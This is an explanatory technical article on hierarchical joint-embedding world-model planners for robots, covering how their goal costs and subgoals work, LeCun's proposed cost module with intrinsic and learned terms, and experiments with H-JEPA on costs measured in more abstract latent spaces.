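# Costs and subgoals in hierarchical joint-embedding planners

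## Background: planning with predicted latent states

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change when a robot or simulated agent takes an action. Before the agent acts, a planner feeds candidate action sequences to the model, assigns each predicted outcome a number called the cost, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. Hierarchical joint-embedding planners are a recent family of such systems that predict the future as learned vectors. They predict on several time scales, so that a coarse plan over long steps sets targets for a fine plan over short ones.

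The idea goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) summarises. The proposal's building block is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the proposal, a separate cost module computes the number that the planner minimises, but the working planners described below mostly minimise a distance instead.

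### Encoder and predictor

A JEPA for planning has two main parts. The encoder turns an observation, usually a camera image, into a vector, the latent state. The predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the latent state one step later. In the notation of Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with $o_t$ for the image and $a_t$ for the action at time $t$:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

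The hat marks a prediction. Training needs only recordings of images and actions. The training procedure encodes two consecutive images, predicts the second vector given the first, and adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. The recordings contain no rewards or task labels, so the same model can later be used for any goal that a user can show as an image.

Why predict vectors when one could predict the next image? Much of an image is unpredictable and doesn't matter. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the example of every blade of grass in a field: a pixel predictor has to place each one, while an encoder can leave them out. And where several futures are possible, a network that must output a single image drifts towards their average, which is a blur, as Dawid and LeCun point out. There is a practical gain too. Assran and colleagues planned robot-arm movements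 with their own model and with Cosmos, a video generator. Cosmos needed four minutes per action, the JEPA 16 seconds, although the JEPA planner tried ten times as many candidates. (Cosmos is also a much bigger network, so the choice of what to predict may not explain the whole gap.)

A planner that works with latent states cannot use information that the encoder leaves out. If two situations have the same latent state, the planner cannot distinguish them by any distance between latent states.

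An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image minimises the prediction loss on its own, because the predictor is then always right. This failure, called collapse, would ruin planning, since every outcome would be at distance zero from every goal. Researchers prevent it in several ways. Assran and colleagues compare predictions with the output of a second encoder, a slowly updated average of the first, and let no training signal flow back through it. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use a pretrained image encoder and keep it frozen. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, add loss terms that make the components of the latent state vary across examples, plus an inverse-dynamics term, which requires that a small network can recover the action from two consecutive latent states. Maes and colleagues use a single regulariser, SIGReg,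 which projects the latent states onto random directions and penalises any departure from a Gaussian distribution along them. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) removed the inverse-dynamics term from a model that solved 97% of its navigation tasks, and its success rate fell to 1%.

Collapse can also be partial. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) trained an encoder on DROID, a collection of robot-arm videos in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. The encoder kept information about the room, which is easy to predict, and dropped information about the arm. SIGReg did not prevent this because the vectors still varied between episodes. Planning failed completely until the researchers added an inverse-dynamics term.

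### Planning on one level

A flat planner uses a single predictor with a single time step. It repeats one loop:

1. Encode the current image as $z_0$ and an image of the goal as $g$.
2. Draw many candidate action sequences of length $H$, the horizon.
3. For each candidate, apply the predictor $H$ times, feeding each predicted latent state back in as the next input.
4. Score the candidate by the distance between its last predicted latent state and the goal, which is the goal cost: $C = \|\hat z_H - g\|_2^2$.
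5. Improve the candidates and repeat steps 3 and 4. A common method, the cross-entropy method, keeps the best few sequences and draws new ones around them.
6. Execute the first action, or the first few, take a new image, and start again.

Suppose a latent state has only two numbers and the predictor adds the action to the state. The current image encodes to (0, 0), the goal to (3, 4), and the horizon is two steps.

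| Candidate actions | Predicted latent states | Goal cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (1, 1) | (1, 0), then (2, 1) | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| (0, 2), then (0, 2) | (0, 2), then (0, 4) | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| (1, 2), then (1, 1) | (1, 2), then (2, 3) | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The planner selects the third candidate, and the robot executes its first action. The predicted latent state was (1, 2). Suppose the gripper slips and the new image encodes to (0.8, 1.7) instead. Continuing the old plan would now lead to (1.8, 2.7), with a cost of 3.13 instead of the predicted 2. Replanning from the new image gives the planner a chance to correct the slip.

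Four flat models recur in the experiments on hierarchy:

- V-JEPA 2-AC, from Assran and colleagues, combines a frozen encoder, trained on over a million hours of video, with a predictor trained on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings.
- DINO-WM, from Zhou and colleagues, learns only a predictor, on top of the frozen image features of an existing network called DINOv2.
- PLDM, from Sobal and colleagues, learns encoder and predictor together from trajectories without rewards.
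- LeWM, from Maes and colleagues, also learns both together, with 15 million parameters and a loss of only two terms.

Their costs differ slightly. V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences, while DINO-WM and LeWM square them. PLDM differs more because it sums the distance to the goal over all predicted steps, so each step spent far from the goal raises the plan's cost.

### Where one level fails

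The predictor takes its own output as input, so errors accumulate from step to step. If each prediction adds an error of 0.01, and the dynamics increase existing errors by 10% per step, the total error is about 0.16 after ten steps and 0.57 after twenty. The number of possible action sequences grows even faster. With ten options per step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10²⁰ of twenty. Assran and colleagues list both problems among the limits of their planner.

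In the simulated task Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which introduces a two-level planner called HWM, reports that flat DINO-WM succeeds in 84% of trials when the goal is 25 time steps ahead on a recorded trajectory, 55% at 50 steps, and 17% at 75. Larger flat models did not close the gap to HWM, and some did worse than smaller ones. These results don't show how much of the decline comes from prediction error and how much from the search, because both get worse with distance.

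Besides distance, a planner can have difficulty when the right path first leads away from the goal. Suppose the two-dimensional latent space from before matches positions on a floor. The agent stands at (0, 0) and the goal is at (0, 2). A wall runs between them at height 1, with a door at (3, 1), and each action moves the agent by at most one unit. A route through the door takes eight steps. A planner with a horizon of three has among its options walking to (3, 0), one unit short of the door, which costs 9 + 4 = 13, and walking up to the wall at (0, 0.9), which costs 1.21. It picks the wall, and does so again when it replans.

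A horizon of eight would fix this, since the door route then ends on the goal at cost zero. But a longer horizon also makes prediction errors and the search worse. If the planner sums plain distances over all eight steps, as PLDM does, the door route costs about 17.8 and waiting at the wall costs 8.8. The door route has the lower sum only at horizons of 17 steps or more. This arithmetic may not predict how a planner performs in a learned latent space, though. On Two Rooms, a navigation task of this kind, Terver and colleagues found that the summed cost did 8% better than the last-step cost. A learned latent space need not reproduce straight-line distance, and a path around a wall may be shorter there than on the floor.

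Real robots have the same problem. To pick up a cup and set it down elsewhere, the gripper has to go to the cup before the place shown in the goal image. Assran and colleagues got V-JEPA 2-AC to do this by supplying two intermediate images by hand, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner worked towards the first image for four time steps, the second for ten and the final one for four. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. With the final image alone, the flat planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* scored 0% with both objects. The two experiments used different training data and trials, so the exact difference means little, but these differences are unlikely to explain a drop to zero. The same flat planner completed two of seven drawer tasks, the ones where a straight push or pull is enough.

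A flat planner's cost can stay the same or rise even while an expert is getting closer to finishing the task. Zhang and colleagues measured the level-1 distance to the goal along expert trajectories in four simulated environments and scored how consistently it fell over time, with 1 meaning a steady fall and 0 no trend. The average scores for the environments lay between 0.48 and 0.75.

### Levels, strides and macro-actions

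A planner could break a task into short pieces, as the hand-made images do in the cup task, but have a model produce the intermediate targets. Dawid and LeCun argue for using more than one model because precise prediction is possible only over short spans and needs a lot of detail. Over long spans, that detail is unnecessary and may even hurt. A hierarchical planner therefore stacks several JEPAs, each with its own predictor and time step. Each layer of the stack is called a level, and level 1 is the finest.

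The stride of a level is the number of steps of the level below that make up one of its own. Zhang and colleagues mostly use a stride of 2, so that one step at level 3 covers four steps at level 1. An upper level also needs something to play the part of an action, and this is the macro-action, a short learned vector that summarises the lower-level actions within one of its steps. For a stride $s$, the second level of their model looks like this:

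$$z^{(2)}_t = E^{(2)}\big(z^{(1)}_{ts}\big), \qquad a^{(2)}_t = A^{(2)}\big(a^{(1)}_{ts}, \ldots, a^{(1)}_{(t+1)s-1}\big)$$

Here $E^{(2)}$ is the level-2 encoder, which takes level-1 latent states as input instead of images, and $A^{(2)}$ is an action encoder that pools $s$ consecutive level-1 actions into one vector. The level-2 predictor takes $z^{(2)}_t$ and $a^{(2)}_t$ and outputs the next level-2 latent state.

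Planning at higher levels makes plans much shorter. In *WARP-JEPA* (2026), which builds on the same kind of hierarchy, one step covers 5 environment steps at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. A plan of 12 macro-actions at level 4 therefore reaches 480 environment steps ahead. A flat planner with level-1 steps would have to chain 96 predictions and search over 96 actions to reach as far.

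Macro-actions can also make each step of the search smaller. For the robot arm, HWM compresses a chunk of movements, each a change in the gripper's pose, into four numbers. Unlike distances in centimetres, these numbers have no physical unit, so a designer can't say in advance which values make sense. HWM therefore takes its search range from the macro-actions that occurred in training.

Planning starts at the top. The highest level $L$ runs the flat planner's search with macro-actions in place of actions, and Zhang and colleagues give it the same kind of cost:

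$$C = \big\|\hat z^{(L)}_{H} - g^{(L)}\big\|_2^2$$

The first latent state of the selected plan then becomes the subgoal for the next level down, and this repeats until level 1 produces real actions. Planners of this kind outperform flat ones on several long tasks.

The vector $g^{(L)}$ can differ from the goal vector a flat planner would use. In HWM, all levels share one latent space, so the goal image gives the same $g$ at every level. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, each level has its own encoder, so one goal image gives a different vector at each level, and two outcomes that are far apart at level 1 may nearly coincide at level 3.

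## LeCun's cost module and what it leaves open at higher levels

A distance to a goal vector measures only where a plan ends, not whether the robot overheats or drains its battery on the way. LeCun (2022) proposed a broader cost that includes such things in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper without experiments. The paper defines the cost of a single state with equations, but it covers planning on several levels with only a diagram and about a page of text.

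### Fixed terms, learned terms and weights

The proposed agent has six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, an actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory stores states with their costs. The cost module assigns each state a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort. The configurator sets up the other five modules for the task at hand.

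The cost of a state $s$ has two parts, and each part is a weighted sum:

$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s)$$

$$\mathrm{IC}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

IC is the intrinsic cost. Its terms are functions that engineers build in and training never changes. For a robot, LeCun lists force overloads, dangerous heat or chemicals, excessive power consumption and low energy reserves. He also allows for drives, such as a term that is low when a legged robot stands up or when people praise it. TC, the trainable cost, is the critic. Its terms are learned, mainly to predict future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ so the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times.

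LeCun wants the intrinsic terms closed to learning and to outside modification, since otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift in a bad direction. Their weights, however, can change. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a tray. It has intrinsic terms for heat and power use, and a critic term for how far the cup is from where it should be. Two plans lead to these predicted values:

| Plan | Heat | Power | Cup | Cost, all weights 1 | Cost, heat weight 0.2 |
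|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the stove | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Around the table | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The heat function is the same in both cost columns, but the planner switches to the stove route once the heat weight falls below 0.5. A fixed term therefore offers little protection if the configurator can reduce its weight. LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails, so he suggests simple reweighting for the intrinsic terms and reserves more flexible changes for the critic. But simple reweighting was enough to change the planner's choice in the table, and LeCun sets no lower limit on a weight.

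On one level, planning follows the same loop as in a flat planner, but the planner adds up the costs of all predicted states $s[1], \ldots, s[T]$:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$$

A burn at step 2 of 10 raises this total even if the last state is perfect, but a goal cost would not count the burn. All modules are differentiable, so the actor can use the gradient of $F$ to improve the actions. Where the cost changes abruptly, LeCun suggests other search methods, such as dynamic programming or tree search.

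The equations have no separate term for the task, so the task has to enter through the weights or through a critic term that the configurator sets up for a subgoal.

### Training the critic

The critic extends the agent's foresight at low computational cost, because a single evaluation replaces many steps of the world model. LeCun describes its training as follows:

1. The intrinsic cost module stores triplets of time, state and intrinsic cost, $(\tau, s_\tau, \mathrm{IC}(s_\tau))$. The states may be real ones or ones that the world model predicted during planning.
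2. The critic retrieves a past state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost a delay $\delta$ later, $\mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta})$.
3. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the error $\|\mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - \mathrm{TC}(s_\tau)\|^2$.

Suppose a robot often runs out of power 50 steps after it leaves its charger with a half-empty battery. If $\delta$ is 50, the critic learns to assign a high cost to the moment of leaving. A planner that predicts only ten steps ahead can then avoid leaving, even though the battery would run out far beyond its horizon. LeCun calls this the simplest scheme and mentions richer targets, such as a discounted sum of future costs. He compares it to critic training in actor-critic reinforcement learning.

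LeCun doesn't discuss two consequences of the formulas. First, the stored intrinsic cost already includes the weights. If the configurator lowers the heat weight from 1 to 0.2, the heat costs in older memories are five times too high for the new setting. Storing each term separately would solve this. Second, the planner counts some costs twice. At every predicted step, it adds the intrinsic cost and the critic's output, which estimates the intrinsic cost $\delta$ steps later. With a horizon of ten and a delay of three, the planner counts the intrinsic costs of steps 4 to 10 twice and those of steps 1 to 3 once. Adding the critic's output only at the last predicted state would avoid the overlap.

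LeCun also wants the critic to provide learned costs for subgoals, but the training recipe doesn't help with these. One of his example subgoals is having a nut on a screw, and a memory of past overheating and low batteries contains nothing about how close the nut is to the screw. He suggests training a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to measure how far the world is from meeting the condition, but he doesn't say what data or loss to use. Elsewhere he mentions learning a critic term from expert demonstrations by inferring which objective the expert seems to optimise. This may be more practical, but it needs demonstrations for every kind of subgoal.

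*Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a Meta AI blog post that previewed the proposal in February, lists how to train the critic and how to build the configurator among the parts still to be defined. The June paper supplied the recipe above for training the critic but left the configurator undefined.

### The two-level diagram

LeCun illustrates hierarchical planning with two levels. The lower level makes four predictions and the upper level two, so the stride is 2. In his notation, $s[t]$ and $a[t]$ are the states and actions of the lower level, and $s2[t]$ and $a2[t]$ are those of the upper level. The upper encoder takes the lower state as its input, $s2[0] = \mathrm{Enc2}(s[0])$. Planning then runs from the top down:

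1. From $s2[0]$ and an abstract action $a2[2]$, the upper predictor computes $s2[2]$. From $s2[2]$ and a second abstract action $a2[4]$, it computes $s2[4]$.
2. The planner evaluates the overall objective, $C(s2[4])$, on this last upper state and searches for the pair of abstract actions that minimises it.
3. It passes the two abstract actions to two cost modules on the lower level, $C(s[2])$ and $C(s[4])$. Each module takes a lower state and an abstract action and measures how well the state fits.
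4. The lower level searches for four real actions, $a[0]$ to $a[3]$, that minimise these two costs.

LeCun describes an upper-level "action" as a target for the lower level rather than a movement, or as a condition that the lower state must satisfy for the upper level's predictions to be accurate. He traces the idea to the servomechanism, a classical control device that receives a target position. Its cost is the squared distance to the target. The device pushes in the direction that reduces this cost, and pushes harder the further it is from the target.

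Meta AI uses the example of a cook making crêpes, with "are the ingredients properly mixed?" as a condition. In the diagram, the overall objective could be a finished crêpe, $a2[2]$ the condition that the ingredients are mixed, and $a2[4]$ the condition that the batter has set in the pan. The upper level leaves details such as how the cook holds the whisk to the lower level, which searches for hand movements that lead to a mixed batter in $s[2]$. The cost $C(s[2])$ measures how close $s[2]$ is to meeting that condition.

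LeCun's paper uses a commute to explain decomposition in general, but doesn't connect the example to the cost modules. Getting to work breaks down into driving to the station and catching a train. The drive breaks down into leaving the house, starting the car and driving. Leaving the house breaks down into standing up, walking to the door and opening it. The agent can't plan the lowest steps, down to muscle movements, until it perceives the obstacles and traffic lights around it.

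The blog post describes the upper-level actions as constraints on the sequence of lower-level states, but in the diagram they apply only to $s[2]$ and $s[4]$. A mixed batter is a subgoal because it is something to achieve by a certain time. But a sleeve must also stay out of the flame at $s[1]$ and $s[3]$, where the diagram has no cost. The one-level planner would penalize a burning sleeve because it adds up the cost of every state. One can assume that the lower level of a hierarchy also computes this sum, but neither the diagram nor the text includes it.

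In LeCun's design, the upper level passes its macro-action down, so the same vector has to work as an input to the upper predictor and as a condition on lower states. A macro-action that only summarises lower-level actions would work as an input but not as a condition. LeCun gives no training method that would produce a vector suited to both uses. The planner of Zhang and colleagues passes down the predicted upper state instead.

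A second version of the diagram keeps the cost modules in the same places but adds uncertainty. Each prediction takes an additional random variable, whose different values lead to different futures. The planner can then minimise the average cost over these futures, or a combination of the average and variance to avoid risk. With three possible outcomes per step, the four lower steps have 81 possible futures and the two upper steps have nine, so looking far ahead takes less computation on the upper level.

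LeCun notes that the procedure is also greedy, because the upper level fixes its actions before the lower level has planned how to meet them. He thinks it would be better to optimise both levels together, alternating between them, but doesn't work out how.

### Where the intrinsic cost belongs

*VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic version of these models, describes LeCun's hierarchical proposal as a blueprint without a concrete training objective or learning algorithm. This is a fair description of the costs above level 1, but it is slightly overstated for the world model, since LeCun names a usable training loss for it and says that its levels can be trained one by one or together.

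LeCun doesn't specify which level's states the intrinsic cost takes as input. He writes that the input is the current state from the perception module or a future state from the world model, and both modules may represent the world at several levels. The two-level diagram shows the task objective and the subgoal costs but no intrinsic cost.

If only level 1 computes the cost, the detailed state can show that the gripper is overheating, but the upper level chooses its plan without this information. It might require the cup to be on the far side of the stove so soon that only the hot route is fast enough. If an upper level computes the cost, the planner can avoid the stove early, but the upper state may no longer include the gripper's temperature. Computing the cost at every level looks like the natural compromise.

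An engineer can write a fixed function that penalises a thermometer reading above 60 degrees, but can't write one for a component of a latent state, because the component's meaning depends on training and differs from level to level. Sensors can supply the current temperature, but the planner needs the temperature of predicted states.

Elsewhere in the paper, LeCun suggests attaching small networks to the predicted latent state and training them to output variables that matter for a class of tasks, to make the encoder keep this information. A separate network of this kind at each level could also supply a predicted temperature to a fixed cost function. But these networks are trained, so only the step from predicted temperature to intrinsic cost would be fixed. A network that underestimates heat would weaken the intrinsic cost as effectively as a low weight.

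### One critic or several

The overview of the architecture shows one critic, and the equations divide it into several terms without assigning them to levels. LeCun neither proposes nor rules out a term for each level. In the section on hierarchical planning, he mentions several cost modules, which the configurator may adjust, but doesn't say which are intrinsic and which belong to the critic.

The training recipe also doesn't specify whether the delay $\delta$ counts level-1 steps or the steps of some other level. With a stride of 2, a delay of four steps spans four level-1 steps at level 1 but 16 at level 3. A critic trained at level 3 would predict much further ahead, but from a less detailed state.

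Separate critics may also be hard to combine. Energy-based models assign a score to each configuration, much as a cost module does. Dawid and LeCun warn that these scores come in arbitrary units, so combining two separately trained models isn't straightforward, and they recommend designs in which components don't have to exchange them. Critics that predict intrinsic cost are less affected because their outputs are on the same scale as that cost, but a learned cost for the nut on the screw has no natural scale. Somebody, or the configurator, would have to decide how much heat is acceptable to get the nut half a turn closer.

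### From a condition to a number

LeCun says what a lower-level cost module should measure but gives no formula for it. The servomechanism suggests a squared distance, which works if the condition is a complete target state. But many conditions can be met by more than one state. For example, a batter can be well mixed in any bowl, anywhere on the counter.

Suppose a lower state consists of two coordinates, and the condition is to be level with a door at $x = 3$, at any $y$. If the planner represents the condition by the single target (3, 4), squared distance assigns a cost of 16 to the state (3, 0), which satisfies the condition, and a cost of only 1 to (2, 4), which does not.

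LeCun's definition suggests a better measure. If the condition is what makes the upper prediction accurate, the planner can check it by encoding the lower state with the upper encoder and comparing the result with the upper prediction. In the example, an upper encoder that keeps only $x$ maps the two states to 3 and 2, so their costs become 0 and 1. The paper doesn't take this step, but the planner of Zhang and colleagues does, according to *WARP-JEPA*, which describes its cost as a squared distance computed after each lower-level prediction has passed through the encoder of the level above. How well this measure works depends on what the upper encoder discards.

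### Who breaks up the task

The paper gives two accounts of where subgoals come from. In the section on hierarchical planning, the upper level's search produces them. In the section on the configurator, LeCun writes that setting subgoals is perhaps the configurator's most important function. The two accounts are compatible if the configurator sets the overall objective and the search finds the steps towards it, but LeCun doesn't say this. He explicitly leaves open how the configurator could learn to break a complex task into achievable subgoals, and in his list of missing pieces he calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

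The paper also has no mechanism for choosing when to set subgoals. The diagram places one after every two lower-level steps, but in the commute, standing up takes a second and the drive takes perhaps half an hour. With a fixed interval, some subgoals will fall in the middle of an activity, where there may be no useful condition to state.

### The 2023 lecture notes

Dawid and LeCun don't answer these questions in their notes, which are based on lectures LeCun gave in July 2022, a month after the paper. They describe the intrinsic cost, the critic and the configurator in a few sentences and leave out the paper's weighted sums and training recipe. In their chapter on the hierarchy, they show two stacked JEPAs making predictions. They mention hierarchical planning there as breaking a task into subtasks that are continually updated with new observations, but they don't assign a cost to either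 level or introduce upper-level actions as conditions.

The notes use changes in the critic to model the influence of culture, norms and other people. The 2022 paper lists social drives, such as seeking company and praise, under the intrinsic cost. These are compatible if the wish for praise is fixed and the agent learns what earns it. Norms would then belong to the critic, which training changes and the configurator may adjust most freely. The protection against drift covers only the intrinsic terms, so it would not cover norms.

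Zhang and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by using only a distance between latent states as their planner's cost.

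## Measuring distance to the goal in a more abstract space

The distance between two latent states depends on the space in which the planner measures it. In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, has to walk to a target location in a maze. The goal image shows the ant at the target with its legs in a particular position, but a trial succeeds if the ant comes within one unit of the target, regardless of its leg position.

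Suppose a level-1 latent state has only two numbers, one for place and one for leg pose, and the goal is (0, 0). One plan ends at (1.2, 0), too far away but with a perfect pose. Another ends at (0.2, 1.5), almost in the right place but with its legs bent. The squared distances to the goal are 1.44 and 2.29, so a flat planner picks the first plan and fails. If an upper encoder keeps only the place, the squared distances become 1.44 and 0.04, and the planner picks the second plan.

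Zhang and colleagues tested whether this also works in learned latent spaces. Their model, H-JEPA, has a separate space for each level, and some of their experiments change only the goal cost.

### A separate latent space for each level

Level 1 of H-JEPA has the architecture of LeWM, and the upper encoders are small two-layer networks. Every level has its own loss, with the same two terms as LeWM:

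$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} = \mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{SIGReg}\big(Z^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The first term is the one-step prediction error at level $\ell$, and $\lambda_\ell$ weights the SIGReg penalty on a batch of latent states $Z^{(\ell)}$. Training starts from random weights and minimises the sum over all levels. Because each upper encoder takes the lower encoder's output as input, prediction errors at the upper levels also change the lower encoders. The level-1 model inside a three-level H-JEPA therefore differs from a LeWM trained alone, which complicates one of the comparisons below.

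The loss doesn't specify what an upper level should leave out, but the level-3 encoder can reduce its prediction error by dropping whatever is unpredictable over the 20 environment steps that one level-3 step covers. SIGReg stops it from dropping everything. The vectors are apparently the same length at every level, since the paper lists a single latent size for each environment (384 numbers on AntMaze, 192 on the other simulated tasks).

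On AntMaze, the top level of the three-level planner begins with five macro-actions, which cover 100 environment steps. Of the five states it predicts, only the last, for step 100, affects its goal cost. The planner shortens this horizon as the episode goes on and skips an upper level once that level's horizon is down to one step.

What an upper level learns also depends on the recordings. AntMaze has two kinds. In one, the ant changes direction at random every ten steps, and in the other it follows the shortest path towards a goal four cells away. Zhang and colleagues trained two levels one after the other so that each could have its own data. With random wandering at level 1 and purposeful walks at level 2, the planner succeeded in 67% of trials, and with the reverse assignment in 2%. With wandering at both levels it reached 11%, less than the 18% of a flat planner trained on the same recordings.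 The researchers think that random wandering has too little structure over long spans for level 2 to form a useful abstraction. (These figures include the effect of subgoals, so they don't measure the goal cost alone.)

### What the higher levels lose

Zhang and colleagues tested what information each level keeps by freezing the trained models and training small networks, called probes, to recover known quantities from the latent states. A probe error of 0 means exact recovery, and an error of 1 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

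On AntMaze, the probes recovered the ant's position accurately at all four levels, but they recovered its body state (27 numbers for joints and velocities) less accurately at higher levels. In FourRoomDistractors, the agent is a dot that has to travel through four rooms while a second dot, the distractor, moves around without affecting the task. The higher levels kept the agent's position but gradually lost the distractor's. In images decoded from the latent states at these levels, the ant's legs blur and the distractor disappears. The researchers call this selective abstraction.

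The distractor moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 environment steps on average. If the jumps occur independently at that rate, one prediction step at level 1, which covers five environment steps, has a 13% chance of including a jump. The chance rises to 25% at level 2, 44% at level 3 and 68% at level 4. If the level 4 encoder kept the distractor's position, predictions of that position would usually be wrong.

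Selective abstraction appears only in the datasets where some parts of the state vary much faster than others. For each dataset, the researchers estimated how fast the different parts vary and divided the highest typical frequency by the lowest. In one AntMaze recording, body state varies with a typical period of about 4 frames and position with one of about 35, a ratio of 8.3. For the full AntMaze, FourRoom and humanoid datasets, the ratios are between 3.1 and 12.7, and the fast part fades at level 2. For Push-T, OGBench Cube (a simulated arm that picks up a cube) and DROID, the ratios are between 1.2 and 1.6, and the levels differ little.

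This is a pattern across six datasets, and the three with small ratios are also the three about manipulating objects, so something else about manipulation might be responsible. The researchers also note that frequency is only a stand-in for predictability, because a fast motion that repeats regularly can be easy to predict.

Probes also don't measure how much a feature contributes to the cost. Suppose an upper encoder keeps the leg pose but shrinks it to a tenth of its size. If there is little noise, a probe can scale the pose back up and recover it perfectly, but the pose now contributes only a hundredth as much to the squared distance. The cost can therefore change a lot between two levels even when probes recover the same information from both.

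### Changing only the cost

For their main test of the cost, Zhang and colleagues switched off the upper planners. A flat planner searches over real actions with the level-1 predictor of a trained H-JEPA, and only the space in which it measures the distance to the goal varies. The native cost is the ordinary level-1 distance. The projected cost passes both the predicted state and the goal through the upper encoders first:

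$$C_k = \big\|\phi_k(\hat z^{(1)}_{H}) - \phi_k(g^{(1)})\big\|_2^2, \qquad \phi_k = E^{(k)} \circ \cdots \circ E^{(2)}$$

For $k = 2$, $\phi_k$ is just the level-2 encoder. No upper level predicts anything or hands down subgoals.

Each configuration was tested on 50 tasks with each of three seeds. On AntMaze, the two-level model succeeded in 31.3% of trials with the projected cost and in 39.3% with its full hierarchical planner. A separately trained LeWM succeeded in 18.0%. For models of every depth, at least one projected cost did better than the model's native cost.

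The three percentages don't reliably show how much of the 21-point gain is due to the cost and how much to planning in levels. Subtracting them attributes 13 points to the cost and 8 to planning in levels, but the shares are quite different for deeper models. With three levels, the best projected cost reaches 22.0% and the full planner 73.3%, so the same subtraction attributes 4 of the 55 points to the cost, and those 4 points are no larger than their standard error. With four levels, it attributes about 9 of 45 points to the cost.

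One reason is that a good cost and a short search probably depend on each other. A flat planner with a good goal cost still has to chain many predictions and search over many actions, and if that fails, a better cost makes little difference. The three-level planner scores its plans in abstract spaces and also shortens the search. A three-level planner that used a single shared space instead, as in HWM, reached only slightly more than half of H-JEPA's success rate on AntMaze. So the abstract spaces seem to matter much more inside the hierarchy than for a flat planner.

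Another problem with the subtraction is its starting point. LeWM differs from the level-1 part of an H-JEPA in its training as well as in its cost. The results for two other tasks show how much this can matter (success in %; LeWM alone reaches 40.7 on FourRoom and 32.0 on Cube):

| Task | Levels in the model | Native level-1 cost | Level-2 projection | Level-3 projection | Level-4 projection | Full hierarchical planner |
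|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoom | 2 | 9.3 | 38.7 | – | – | 81.3 |
| FourRoom | 3 | 43.3 | 65.3 | 71.3 | – | 96.0 |
| FourRoom | 4 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 80.0 |
| Cube | 2 | 24.0 | 13.3 | – | – | 47.3 |
| Cube | 3 | 24.7 | 28.0 | 14.0 | – | 60.0 |
| Cube | 4 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 55.3 |

On FourRoom, results with the native cost alone range from 9.3% to 68.7%, presumably because training more levels on top changes the level-1 space. The four-level model beats LeWM by 28 points without any projection. Comparisons within a row are more reliable because the world model and planner settings stay the same. In these, projection adds 29 points for the two-level model, 28 for the three-level model and only 3 for the four-level model, whose native cost was already good.

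On Cube, projection doesn't help in the flat test, and the level-3 and level-4 projections roughly halve success. The full planner, however, more than doubles it. The planner settings largely explain this difference. Levels 3 and 4 have a horizon of one step from the start, so the full planner skips them and never uses the costs that do so badly in the flat test.

The two-level model's result on Cube is harder to explain, because its full planner uses the level-2 goal cost. According to *WARP-JEPA*, though, the planner runs only one top-level search per episode on this task. After that, level 1 measures the distance to the goal in its own space. A coarse cost may be good enough for the first rough movement but not for closing the gripper on a cube, and in the flat test it has to guide the whole episode. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

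On AntMaze and FourRoom, by contrast, level 1 keeps using the more abstract goal cost until the end, even after the upper levels drop out. So the designer has already decided, for each task, whether the final approach needs the detail of the less abstract space. A new task would require the same decision, and the frequency ratio of the recordings may help with it.

Push-T adds little to the comparison between costs. Projected and native costs give similar results with two and three levels, and the four-level model almost always fails under any cost. That model needs training clips of at least 121 environment steps, but the recordings average only 125, so it could train on just 14% of the clips available to LeWM.

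### Why a projection might help

On the two navigation tasks, changing the space of the goal cost can improve planning by itself, but the experiment doesn't show why. One explanation, from the ant example, is that the upper encoders remove details that don't matter for the goal. They may also remove prediction errors. LeWM's planner on AntMaze looks up to 23 steps ahead, and after that many steps the predicted leg pose is probably wrong. A level-1 distance includes this error, while a projected cost mostly leaves it out. Scoring encodings of real future images in both spaces could separate the two explanations, because those encodings contain no prediction error.

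A comparison with an arbitrary projection would also help. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) measured the goal cost along a few selected directions of the latent space and compared this with using the same number of random directions. On most tasks, the selected directions matched the full distance, and random ones performed similarly. Random directions did worse than the selected ones only where the selected ones improved on the full distance. A comparable control for H-JEPA would be an untrained upper encoder of the same shape, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

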